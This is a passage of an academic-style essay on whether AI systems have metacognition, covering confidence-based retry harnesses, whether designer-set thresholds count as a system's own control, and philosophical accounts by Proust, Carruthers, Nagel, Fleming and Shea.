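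These comparisons show that the whole package works, but they don't isolate the effect of using confidence to decide which questions get another attempt, which matters most for the coupling requirement. The independent attempts, for example, had no feedback from earlier ones. Cao and colleagues tested this effect directly on just 100 questions. The harness got 47.0% right, compared with 45.7% for a version that made the same average number of attempts but allocated them at random. With so few questions, the harness's true accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Four attempts produced at least one correct answer to only 53% of these questions, compared with 44% for a single attempt, so even perfect allocation could not have helped much.

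The stopping decisions are clearer evidence that the scores help to identify answers that need no more work. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random. Most of the accuracy gain may still come from the retries and the final choice among attempts.

How well the method works also depends on the model. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6's scores passed all the researchers' tests of discrimination and calibration. Gemma 4's feeling of knowing was barely better than chance at distinguishing problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't, so a harness could make little use of it.

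Unlike the people in Ackerman's experiments, who lowered their standard as they went, the harness applies the same rule after each attempt until it reaches a fixed limit of four. It also predicts whether the current answer is right, not whether another attempt would help. On a question the model can never answer, this harness would use all four attempts, whereas one built on the value of computation would stop after the first.

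### Three causes of longer reasoning

A model might write more on harder problems because they have more steps. Adding ten numbers takes more lines than adding two, and the model need not estimate anything to write them all. It might also have learned to give long answers to certain kinds of problem, for instance because long traces on olympiad questions earned more reward in training. That explanation would be first-order, since the model would be responding to the type of problem. A third possibility, and the only one of the three in which monitoring is coupled to effort, is that the model keeps a running estimate of its own success and continues until the estimate is high enough or stops improving.

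All three explanations predict that reasoning gets longer as difficulty rises, so we cannot distinguish them using the usual graphs of tokens against difficulty. Experimenters would need to vary one cause while holding the others constant.

| What drives the length | More steps, similar wording | Same steps, harder-looking wording | Same problem and text so far, lower internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
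| Number of steps | Longer | No change | No change |
| Learned length for this kind of problem | No change | Longer | No change |
| Running estimate of success | Longer if confidence takes longer to rise | Longer only if the wording lowers confidence | Longer, unless success now seems hopeless |

The first change is easy to make with puzzles, but a tower with more disks also looks harder. A better version would keep the same number of disks and start some of them closer to their final positions. For the second change, an experimenter could present an ordinary sum as a question from an international competition.

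*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a model as the amount of reasoning in the trace up to the earliest point from which the model can reach the correct answer. Any reasoning after that point is unnecessary, but it could come from either a habit of writing at length or doubt about the answer. Measuring the model's confidence at that point would help to distinguish the two. If the model is already 99% confident and writes another 3,000 tokens, doubt is an unlikely reason.

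Existing results rule out few explanations of how long a model reasons. The number of steps a puzzle needs cannot by itself explain why models explore at length after solving an easy puzzle, or why their traces are short on the hardest puzzles, which need the most steps. Graves's networks might have set their number of computation steps from the count of non-zero inputs, which was available from the start, without tracking how the computation was going.

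The most direct test of a running estimate would be to change the model's confidence. Steering its internal activations would be better than inserting numbers into its text, as Theron did, provided the direction represents confidence rather than just a tendency to stop. A direction built by comparing traces about to end with traces about to continue would probably represent both. Researchers could instead find the confidence direction using short factual questions, where there is no reasoning to prolong, then apply it halfway through a long solution. If lowering confidence made the model check its work and raising it made the model finish early, with the problem and the text so far unchanged, its confidence would be regulating its effort.

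## Whether a threshold set by a designer can be a system's own control

Even if an experiment showed that a model's confidence regulates how long it reasons, one could object that someone else decided how much confidence is enough. Cao and colleagues, for example, designed the stopping rule in their harness themselves. This is the basis of the charge that AI systems merely apply thresholds to their outputs. As an argument, it runs:

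1. A system controls its own behaviour through self-evaluation only if the rule that links its evaluations to its actions is its own.
2. A rule is not a system's own if someone else chose it.
3. Engineers or users choose the rules that link AI systems' confidence to their actions.
4. Therefore, AI systems do not control their own behaviour through self-evaluation.

Together with the coupling requirement, this would mean that no AI system has metacognition, however accurate its confidence is. Premise 3 is doubtful for rules that a model learns in training, since nobody writes those down. Premise 2 is also doubtful when applied to people.

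### Thresholds that people get from others

Koriat and Goldsmith made students more cautious by raising the penalty for errors. A teacher who sets a pass mark influences when a student stops revising, and evolution presumably gave people some of their caution about risk. In all these cases, the control still seems to be the person's own.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that the experimenters chose the payoffs, not the threshold. Suppose an exam gives one point for a correct answer and takes away four for an error, so answering raises a student's expected score only above 80% confidence. Ana knows the payoffs and works out the 80% herself. Ben's teacher tells him to leave blank anything he is less than 80% sure of. If the penalty drops to one point, Ana will lower her threshold to 50%, while Ben will keep using 80% until someone tells him to change it.

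This is a real difference, but Ben still judges each answer and withholds the doubtful ones. He controls which questions he answers, though he does not control the standard. Premise 2 overlooks this possibility.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. The robot can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. If it still has only its builder's goals, then people have only their genes' goals, because natural selection shaped them as vehicles for their genes. Dennett is arguing about whether a machine's states have meaning of their own, but his reasoning also applies to thresholds. If the robot's caution is not its own because the builder installed it, then the caution people inherit is not their own either.

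A rule can be a system's own even when someone else chose it deliberately. Ben's teacher deliberately chose the 80% threshold, and Ben still controls his answers. So an engineer's foresight, which Dennett acknowledges evolution lacks, does not by itself stop a threshold from being the system's own.

These parallels undermine premise 2, but they don't show that any particular AI system controls itself. A thermostat also acts on a threshold that someone else set, and few people would say it controls itself.

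### What triggers behaviour and what structures it

Fred Dretske offers a better reason to treat designers' rules differently. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warm. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace, perhaps the friend's wish to let the dog out in warm weather. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives a similar example, in which moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring cause.

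When a classifier withholds an answer, the triggering cause is a low confidence score. The structuring cause is whatever made low scores lead to withholding and set the threshold at, say, 80%. For a hand-written rule, the structuring cause includes an engineer who knew that low scores often accompany errors.

Dretske thinks learning can build such a link without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain already registers the light. With training, that state comes to cause lever-pressing because it occurs when the light is on. In Dretske's view, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes at least a simple belief.

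On this account, a learned threshold could be the system's own control while a hand-written one is not, even if both produce identical abstentions. Both exist because low scores accompany errors, but that fact shaped the hand-written threshold only through the engineer's understanding of it, whereas it shaped the learned one through the consequences of the system's own answers. Designers usually choose the rewards in training, but that need not matter, since an experimenter also decides when the rat's lever delivers food.

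A threshold that engineers tune on labelled examples falls between one chosen entirely by a designer and one set by the system itself. The network's errors on those examples help determine the threshold, but the engineers run the search and choose the acceptable error rate, and the tuning does not change the network.

Butlin (2022) objects in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to give the label "panda" in response to internal patterns that accompany pictures of pandas. It therefore satisfies the conditions, yet it pursues no goal. Its training supplied the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin thinks agency requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, so that a system learns to produce an output because of what the output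 makes possible later.

Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, meets this requirement. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there and γ is a discount on future reward. Suppose an agent values searching for a fact at 0.3. It searches, which costs 0.05, and reaches a state in which it values answering at 0.9. If γ is 1, the result is −0.05 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.55, so the agent raises its estimate of the value of searching, although the search itself brought only a cost.

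Butlin's condition defines agency rather than ownership of a threshold, but it distinguishes between rules that look alike. A model that learned to say "I don't know" by copying human examples would fail it. A model that learned from rewards when to abstain on unrelated questions would apparently fail too, because its answers do not affect which questions it gets next. A system that learned when to search would pass, and Butlin would still count it as an agent after its training ended.

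Even the right kind of learning does not guarantee self-evaluation. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) points out that the state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, that a switch is closed and that pressing the lever will produce food. He doubts that Dretske can say which of these it has the function of indicating. The same doubt applies to a learned signal for abstaining, which might accompany the model's own errors or only a type of question that rarely earns reward. If it accompanies only the type of question, the model has acquired a rule of its own that is still first-order.

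### Five ways to link confidence to action

Engineers link confidence to action in several ways, and the charge is more plausible for some than for others.

| Arrangement | Where the comparison takes place | What can change it | Would the system adjust if costs changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold in outside code | In the software, after the model has produced a score | An engineer who edits the code | No |
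| Threshold that engineers tune on data | In the software, after the model has produced a score | Engineers who repeat the search with new data or a new error limit | Not until they retune it |
| Threshold in a prompt | Inside the model, if it follows the instruction | Whoever writes the prompt | Only if the prompt gives the new costs or a new threshold |
| Rule that the model learns in training | Inside the model, perhaps with no explicit number | Further training | Not after training ends, unless it has learned to respond to information about costs |
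| Threshold that the system revises from its own errors and goals | Inside the system | The system's own experience, or a change in its goals | Yes, if it detects the change |

A model whose prompt states a threshold is in Ben's position, although Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed such thresholds only loosely. If the prompt gives payoffs instead, the model is in Ana's position, provided it can work out the threshold and apply it.

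A system of the last kind would have reason to revise its threshold if its confidence proved inaccurate or if the penalty for errors changed. Suppose an error loses four points, and the system discovers that it is right only 70% of the time when it is 80% confident, but 80% of the time when it is 90% confident. It should raise its threshold to 90%. If the penalty then drops to one point, it should lower the threshold to the confidence level at which it is right half the time.

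Control may not require such revision. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) distinguishes control, which changes what a system is currently producing, from adaptation, which carries the result into its later behaviour. A system with a fixed threshold could then control its answers without adapting.

Even a threshold that the system revises would not fully satisfy premise 2, because an engineer may have written the procedure for revising it. If the system could also revise that procedure, it would need another procedure to do that. People did not choose how they learn from mistakes either. If a rule were a system's own only when nobody else had chosen any part of it, nobody would control anything.

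### Where the system ends

Whether a comparison takes place inside a system depends on what the system includes. In MIRROR, Wang used an external router to select which parts of a task a language model should attempt. The router is part of the controller if the system includes both the model and its software, but it is control from outside if the system is only the model.

*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a program with the same ambiguity. One neural network fills in a Sudoku puzzle, another identifies the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. The program finds and corrects its own mistakes if these three components count as one system, but if they count as separate programs, the second and third are checking and correcting the first one's work.

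The best case for counting the parts together is that the agent's behaviour depends on all of them. We count a decision as a person's own even when one part of her brain makes it using signals from another. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, treat an agent as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow, which determines what happens next. They propose adding a monitor that follows the whole run and a controller that intervenes when the monitor signals a problem. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, likewise argue that language models are not yet agents, but that combining one with a suitable architecture and extra modules might produce one.

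Yona and colleagues' proposal to make uncertainty an agent's control layer also divides the work between model and software. The model would supply its uncertainty, and the surrounding software would run the searches and return the results.

Judging one part of a system alone can also be misleading. Shakarian cites a system for turning text into equations in which fewer than half of the suspected errors were real (a precision of 0.488). The whole system still reached an accuracy of 0.877, because a false alarm only triggered a second check by a more powerful model.

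The strongest objection to counting the parts as one system is that it could excuse almost any failure of self-control. Suppose a student answers every question and a teacher crosses out the doubtful answers. Together they withhold doubtful answers, but we would not credit the student with restraint. Ji and colleagues' framework covers regulation across models, tools, users, organisations and institutions. If the system includes all of these, the engineer who retunes a threshold is part of it too, and hardly any threshold would come from outside.

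Upreti and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring an agent's observable behaviour over a whole run, whatever its internal design. These scores are useful for comparing products, but a model with good judgement could get the same score as one with poor judgement and a good external controller.

One way to decide what counts as part of the system is to ask what would happen if engineers replaced the language model. MIRROR's router relied on scores from earlier tests. If the new model had different weaknesses and nobody updated the scores, the router would still guard against the old model's weaknesses. Software that read the current model's uncertainty would respond to the new model immediately, though engineers might have to rescale the uncertainty scores. This makes Yona and colleagues' design a better candidate for a single self-monitoring system, because the software's behaviour depends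 on the model's current state.

If the system includes the router software, the comparison takes place inside the system, but Wang still chose the router's limits.

### Tests that people would fail

If a rule can come from outside a system and still be its own, something else has to distinguish the system's own control from someone else's. One possible test is whether the comparison with the threshold takes place inside the system. A student who sets an alarm to tell her when to stop revising would fail this test, because the clock makes the comparison, yet she still controls when she stops. Passing the test also shows little, because an engineer could move a fixed threshold from outside code into a network's last layer without changing what the threshold does or who chose it.

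Another candidate is a history of learning, as in Dretske's account. Ben would fail this test on the morning he first hears the 80% rule, because he has not yet learned anything from its consequences. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) considers a more extreme case, where we become convinced that someone has existed for only five minutes. He argues that we would still explain this person's behaviour by their reasons, so such explanations cannot be about what the person learned in the past.

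Butlin takes the opposite view of a similar case, in which a perfect replica of an adult forms by chance in a swamp. In Butlin's view, the replica would not be an agent at first. Nor would a system that engineers trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-learning agent, even if the two behaved identically. This position is consistent, but it means no experiment on a system's present behaviour could show whether its control is its own.

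*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests a compromise, in which builders load a machine with states that will become representations once it interacts with its environment. In the same way, a threshold set by a designer might become a system's own if the system's experience later kept it in place. But it would be hard to say when this happened. Dennett reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem for Dretske, asking whether some signal marks the end of the practice session.

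Flexibility is more promising, because it captures the difference between Ana and Ben. Ludwig notes that the same belief leads to different actions depending on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted him might do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall. In the same way, 70% confidence might be enough to answer in a pub quiz but not in court.

People only partly pass this test of flexibility, since the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study raised their thresholds by less than the payoffs justified. A one-line program that reads the penalty c from a file and sets its threshold to c/(1 + c) would adjust perfectly. A strict version of the test would therefore exclude many people but not this program.

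That program seems to have no stake in the result. Perhaps a threshold is a system's own only if it serves the system's own goals. Dennett describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If it is shipped to Panama, it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight equally well. Its mechanism has not changed, but once its new owner wants it to detect the local coin, accepting an American quarter is a mistake. A classifier with a threshold in outside code is similar. If a new customer minds errors less, some of its sensible abstentions become mistakes, although the network has not changed.

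On Butlin's account, some AI systems have goals because they produce their outputs as a result of similar outputs having been rewarded. Designers chose those rewards, but if that made the goals someone else's, then by Dennett's argument about genes, our goals would not be our own either.

People would often fail a strict version of this test too. A bank clerk who applies a lending limit she thinks is too low would fail because she is serving her employer's goal. She would pass a weaker version, which requires only that applying the limit serve some goal of hers, such as keeping her job. An agent that learned through reinforcement learning to follow the thresholds in its instructions could also pass the weaker version. A fixed threshold in the software around a classifier passes only one of the four tests, the test of location, and only if that software counts as part of the system.

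## Whether control is part of metacognition or only evidence of it

The coupling requirement could be wrong no matter who sets the threshold, because control could accompany metacognition without being part of it. Control might be only a sign of metacognition, as a cough is a sign of a cold. Or it might be what philosophers call a constitutive condition, part of what makes something metacognition, as being unmarried is part of what makes a man a bachelor. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which it is.

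### Three versions of the requirement

The strictest version is the occurrent claim, that a state is metacognitive only if it regulates something when it occurs. The weaker functional claim is that the state must be disposed to regulate something, or have the function of doing so, but need not do so every time. On the evidential claim, metacognition does not require regulation. Regulation is only one way for observers to detect metacognition, and a verbal report might be another.

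The occurrent claim excludes from metacognition the ratings of the student whose invigilator turns her textbook pages at a fixed pace. The functional claim includes them because she would go back to the pages she rated poorly if the invigilator let her. The evidential claim also includes them, because they are judgments about her own knowledge, whatever she would do with them.

A thing can also have a function without being disposed to perform it. A failed kidney still has the function of filtering blood, since that is why people have kidneys, but it is no longer disposed to do so. Similarly, a person's doubts might have the function of making her check her answers, because such doubts have prevented errors in the past, even if, after an injury, they no longer dispose her to check.

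### Feelings that guide thinking

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Joëlle Proust follows Nelson and Narens in defining metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. She uses "cognitive activity" to mean activity that aims at information, such as trying to remember a name.

She distinguishes conceptual from procedural metacognition. The conceptual form relies on beliefs, such as a student's belief that she is bad at remembering dates. The procedural form relies on feelings. When someone searches her memory for a name, her brain registers features of the search, such as how quickly it gets going, and compares them with those of past searches that succeeded. This produces a conscious feeling, perhaps that the name is on the tip of her tongue, which encourages her to keep trying.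 She can use the feeling without having any concept of memory or knowledge.

Proust (2016) argues in the blog post *How does metacognition work?* that such feelings respond to the "vehicle" of a thought, the neural activity that carries it, and not to its content. Similarly, a listener can tell from the crackling that a phone line is bad without making out the words.

Some of her evidence comes from children who cannot yet describe their uncertainty. In one experiment, three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which object went with which animal. When they later picked an object and rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces, their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered the pair. In another experiment, 12- and 18-month-olds pointed to the box where they thought an experimenter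 had hidden a toy. The toy was out of reach, but the infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box.

Proust argues that memory strength cannot explain the infants' persistence, because persistence should then have varied only with how long they had to wait. But memories can differ in strength even after the same delay, and a strong memory could make an infant both point correctly and search longer. The smiley-face experiment fits her account better, though the children's gaze did not regulate their learning or their answers. If the occurrent claim is right, some of the best evidence for procedural metacognition in young children would therefore come from an evaluation that was not metacognitive.

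Proust's own position is closer to the functional claim. She says people can use metacognitive feelings "or decide not to use" them, so a feeling can be metacognitive even when someone ignores it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she gives an even broader definition that doesn't mention control and covers any cognitive subsystem "epistemically evaluated or described by another subsystem".

### Representing one's own mind

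Peter Carruthers thinks regulation is not enough for metacognition. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he complains that researchers use the word for two different things. The first is executive control, which includes directing attention and managing the contents of working memory. The second is metarepresentation of oneself, which means representing one's own mental states as mental states. He thinks researchers on human metacognition usually study the second.

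A person or a monkey deciding whether to decline a memory test needs only the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever the image in memory shows. This rule is only about the screen, even though the person might later explain her choices by mentioning her memory.

Carruthers predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still opt out sensibly but judge their own uncertainty poorly. The experiment he later helped run with autistic adults found roughly that. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) reports that the same group of researchers also found that people's explicit confidence judgments got worse when they had to think about other people's minds at the same time, but not when they had to do a different, equally demanding task.

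These results suggest that explicit confidence judgments draw on abilities that opting out does not, but they do not settle which of the two counts as metacognition. Proust objects that defining metacognition as second-order settles by definition what should be an empirical question. Carruthers's proposal in *Two Concepts* partly avoids this objection, since he suggests dropping the word "metacognition" and studying the two processes separately. He has since accepted that some animals may have a simpler kind of metacognition, which represents a mental state without any model of the mind.

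If metacognition is metarepresentation, coupling between monitoring and control is not sufficient for it, because a monkey that opts out for a first-order reason regulates its behaviour without representing its own mind. Nor is coupling obviously necessary, since someone who thinks "I don't really know this" represents her own mind even if the thought changes nothing.

In her interview with Marshall, Proust argues that this view leaves central facts about self-evaluation unexplained. If people judged themselves as they judge others, it would be unclear why they often have to start a task before they can predict whether they will succeed, why larger print makes a sentence seem more likely to be true, or why correcting this illusion helps only for a while. Carruthers could reply that starting a task gives people evidence about themselves that they lack about others. The print illusion is harder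 for him to explain, because it suggests that people respond to how easily they can read a sentence before they form any view about their own minds.

*Submetacognition*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, contrasts with Carruthers's metarepresentational account. It proposes that flexible action rarely, if ever, requires people to represent their own mental states, because they can keep track of their own behaviour instead. Someone who notices that she has paused over a question could look up the answer without thinking that she is unsure. If so, even flexible human behaviour that looks metacognitive would be weak evidence of metarepresentation.

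### Objections to procedural metacognition

If metacognition need not represent mental states, Proust has to explain why it does not occur all over the brain. *The Meanings of Metacognition* (Nagel, 2014) discusses how people combine information from different senses. When someone judges the width of a box by sight and touch, her brain gives more weight to the more precise sense. If the errors of sight and touch have standard deviations σ_s and σ_t, the best weight for sight is σ_t²/(σ_s² + σ_t²).

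Suppose the box looks 10 cm wide and feels 12 cm wide, with standard deviations of 1 cm for sight and 2 cm for touch. Sight gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 10.4 cm. If dim light raises the standard deviation for sight to 4 cm, the weight of sight falls to 0.2 and the estimate rises to 11.6 cm. The reliability of a cognitive process regulates what the person perceives, and does so almost perfectly.

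Nagel says the reduced influence of sight in the dark is not metacognition, because no part of the brain has to assess how reliable sight is and act on that assessment. In the dark, a wider spread of neurons responds to what the person sees, and this automatically reduces the influence of sight on the result.

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) would count a very similar case as metacognition. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, they define metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. In their example, the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line, and the variation among the neurons indicates how reliable that representation is. If the brain uses this variation to set how much influence the representation has, they call the variation a metacognitive representation.

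Both sides agree that reliability makes a difference but disagree about whether anything represents it. The same problem arose with Thompson sampling, where an agent explores more when its networks give different outputs, although nothing in the agent compares them. Nagel's position seems better here because, if the width of the neural response weakens the signal directly, calling it a representation of reliability adds little to the explanation.

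Langland-Hassan raises a similar worry about movement. Swatting a fly involves predicting where one's hand will go and comparing the prediction with what happens. If a process is metacognitive whenever it monitors and corrects another without concepts, then swatting flies and jumping rope are metacognitive. He also doubts that feelings represent properties of the neural vehicle, since Proust explains feelings with a computational model, and the same computation could in principle run on something other than neurons.

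Proust replies that metacognition is something a whole person or animal does, that it regulates activities aimed at information, and that it works through conscious feelings. Before jumping over a stream, people ask whether they can jump it, not whether they know enough about it. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light controls how much light reaches the eye, but in her 2016 post she says its function is to protect the eye, not to improve what the person knows. Squinting at a distant sign, by contrast, is a way of trying to see.

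The condition about information is the more convincing part of this reply. The condition about consciousness conflicts with her remark in the post that squinting expresses metacognitive monitoring whether or not the person is conscious of it. It would also exclude cases that other researchers want to include, such as a patient Shea and colleagues mention who adjusted to the difficulty of a task without any feeling of effort.

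As a second objection, Nagel suggests that these feelings guide thinking only when people take them to be about one of their own mental states, such as remembering. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people had to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the task had felt difficult. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that background music would make recall harder.

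The experiment shows that what people believe about a feeling can change its effect, but not that they always need such a belief. Nagel also cites a study in which people learned from feedback to treat statements that were easy to read as false, without reporting that the colour of the print had influenced them. She compares learning what such a feeling means with a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food. But the cat can learn this without taking the sound to be about its own mind, so people might also learn to use a feeling without attributing a mental state to themselves.

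### Confidence in one's own decisions

Stephen Fleming's account relies less on concepts and on control. He defines metacognition as the mechanisms by which people form beliefs about their own mental operations. People can then use these beliefs to regulate themselves or to tell others how sure they are. He distinguishes uncertainty about the world from confidence that one's own decision is correct.

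Fleming and Dan Bang ran an experiment that separated uncertainty about a stimulus from confidence in a choice. People watched moving dots, then saw a boundary line and judged whether the dots had moved clockwise or counterclockwise of it. Suppose a participant's best estimate is that the dots moved 5 degrees clockwise of vertical, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the boundary is vertical, the probability that "clockwise" is correct is 69%. If the boundary is 10 degrees further counterclockwise, the probability is 93%. The participant is equally uncertain about the direction in both cases, but should be more confident in answering "clockwise" in the second. In Fleming's notation, confidence is p(d = a | z, a), the probability that the participant's choice a matches the true answer d, given that choice and their internal evidence z.

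Brain scans showed signs of uncertainty about the dots' direction in areas that process vision and space, and signs of confidence in part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Fleming cautions that the researchers varied uncertainty by changing the dots, so some of the difference between areas could reflect what people saw.

Fleming says that sensitivity to uncertainty is not by itself evidence of metacognition, which puts him closer to Nagel on combining the senses. He also calls opting out ambiguous, because an animal could decline either when it is unsure about the stimulus or when it expects its decision to be wrong. O'Neill (2025) describes Fleming's account as an emerging perspective but notes that it does not explain how people compute the probabilities involved.

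Researchers can test confidence in this sense by comparing people's ratings with their accuracy, without observing any control. This fits the view that control is only evidence of metacognition, but does not prove it, because we can measure something without observing everything that makes it what it is. For example, a doctor can weigh a heart without seeing it pump, though pumping may be part of what makes it a heart.

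### Evaluations that regulate nothing

The three versions of the requirement differ most clearly on evaluations that have no effect. One example is a student who realises, after handing in her exam, that one of her answers was shaky. Another is a patient whose confidence is accurate but no longer influences his choices, a combination that research on OCD suggests but has not firmly established. A third is a monitor of the kind Nelson and Narens describe, which observes like a spy without intervening, and a fourth is a confidence score that a program logs but nothing reads.

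| Case | Occurrent claim | Functional claim | Evidential claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who has handed in her exam | Not metacognition | Metacognition | Metacognition |
| Patient whose confidence has no effect | Not metacognition | Metacognition if a past function is enough, but not if he needs a working disposition | Metacognition |
| Spylike monitor | Not metacognition | Not metacognition, unless it exists to guide something | Metacognition, if it evaluates the system's own cognition |
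| Score that nothing reads | Not metacognition | Not metacognition, unless it was built to guide something | Metacognition only if it represents the chance of being right |

The occurrent claim has an odd consequence for the student. If the examiner gave back her paper, her doubt would become metacognitive as soon as she used it, even though the doubt itself had not changed. The claim is more plausible as a description of metacognition as a whole activity, because having the means to control something does not amount to controlling it.

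The functional claim needs limits, because almost any score would regulate something if an engineer attached a threshold to it. One could require that the system, as it is now built, would act on its evaluation if it had the chance. The student meets this requirement, since she would act if she got her paper back, but the score doesn't, because someone would have to write new code. The patient has chances to act, but the mechanism is broken, so he meets the requirement only if a past function is enough. Whether he qualifies would then depend on his history, which brings back the difficulties with Dretske's account of learned control.

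Anyone who holds that control is only evidence of metacognition has to explain what makes a state an evaluation without relying on what the state does. A correlation with accuracy cannot be enough. People often answer more slowly when they are wrong, but slowness is not a judgment that they are wrong. Shea and colleagues distinguish metacognitive information, which merely correlates with a property of a cognitive process, from a metacognitive representation of that property. They say information becomes a metacognitive representation when the system represents it and uses it for control.

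This is a strong argument for the functional claim, because it gives control a role in making a state an evaluation. But a representation can also be used in reasoning. The student might conclude from her doubt that she has probably failed, and do nothing about it. Its role in her reasoning may be enough to make the doubt a judgment about her answer.

### Telling someone else

The student could also tell a friend how unsure she is. Shea and colleagues argue that people developed explicit confidence for this purpose. Unconscious processes within one brain can learn which sources of information to trust, but they have no access to how reliable another person's information is. Explicit confidence lets people tell each other how reliable their information is. In their example, a hunter who has lost sight of a rabbit can follow the lead of another who tells him she has a reliable fix on it.

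Supra-personal control regulates what a group does, not just what one individual does. Pairs making a joint judgement about what they see do significantly better when they can share how confident they are. People can also teach each other how to respond to uncertainty. For example, a child who runs out of animals to name can learn from someone else to think of farm animals first and then pets.

Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation is limited. They predict that in a new joint task, stopping people from discussing their confidence should do a kind of damage that stopping them from discussing the task itself does not. Even if the prediction is right, the result would show that sharing confidence is useful, but not that sharing is the reason people have it.

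Counting reports as control stretches Nelson and Narens's framework, because part of what the first hunter changes when she speaks is the second hunter's decision. Her report is control only if the two hunters form one system, and external routers raised the same problem of where the system's boundary lies. Some people also exaggerate their confidence to win an argument, and their reports may regulate the group effectively while misrepresenting their own evaluations.

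If every report counted as control, the coupling requirement would exclude very little. A score in a log would satisfy it as soon as an engineer read the log and used it to retrain the network. One could instead count only reports that a system makes to coordinate with others on a shared task. The hunter's report would then qualify, but a rating a volunteer gives in a psychology experiment might not, since it doesn't affect what the volunteer or the experimenter does next.

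Shea and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether control is necessary. They write that all metacognition is a form of cognitive control, but their glossary says that it serves control "often, but not exclusively". If "control" in the glossary means only control within one person, reports that influence other people could explain part of this difference. Private reflection that never influences anyone would still be an exception to the claim that all metacognition is control.

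### The thermostat

Coupling is also not sufficient for metacognition. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on when its sensor reads 18°C. If someone warms the sensor with a hand, the heating goes off, which shows that the reading controls the heating. But the thermostat monitors the temperature of a room, not a cognitive process. The coupling requirement needs a further condition on what the system monitors.

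A better thermostat shows how demanding that condition has to be. Suppose it estimates the temperature as 19°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C, decides that the room is below 20°C, and calculates an 84% chance that this decision is correct. If it takes another reading whenever that chance is below 90%, its confidence in its own decision regulates whether it gathers more information.

This device meets the functional and even the occurrent claim, and its 84% has the same mathematical form as confidence in Fleming's account, but few people would say that it has metacognition. Each of the main accounts can explain why, though every explanation has a drawback.

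| Account | What it requires besides a link to action | Why the better thermostat fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proust | An activity aimed at information, which the whole agent regulates through conscious feelings | It has no conscious feelings | Feelings are hard to verify in animals and machines, and people seem to regulate some of their thinking without them |
| Carruthers | Representation of one's own mental states | It represents no mental states | Much of the behaviour that animals and infants share with adults no longer counts |
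| Nagel | A feeling that the person takes to be about her own mental state | It has no such feeling | It is unclear that people always interpret the feelings that guide them |
| Fleming | A belief that one's own decision is correct or incorrect | Its calculation is not a belief about a mental operation | The mathematics does not show what counts as a belief or a mental operation |
| Shea and colleagues | A representation of a property of a cognitive process | Its temperature estimate is not cognitive | They need a separate account of which processes are cognitive |

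For Fleming and for Shea and colleagues, whether a device counts as metacognitive depends on whether it is doing anything cognitive. That is easy to deny for a thermostat but harder to deny for a language model, because the model's answers to factual questions look much more like the product of cognition than a temperature estimate does.

Every condition in the table excludes the thermostat even without the coupling requirement. The requirement makes a difference only when an evaluation meets the extra condition but regulates nothing, as with the student's doubt about the exam she has handed in. Excluding her doubt because she can no longer change the answer seems wrong, so the occurrent claim fails. The functional claim avoids this result, but so does the evidential claim. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a state could be a judgment about one's own thinking if it had never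 had any tendency to guide thought or action.
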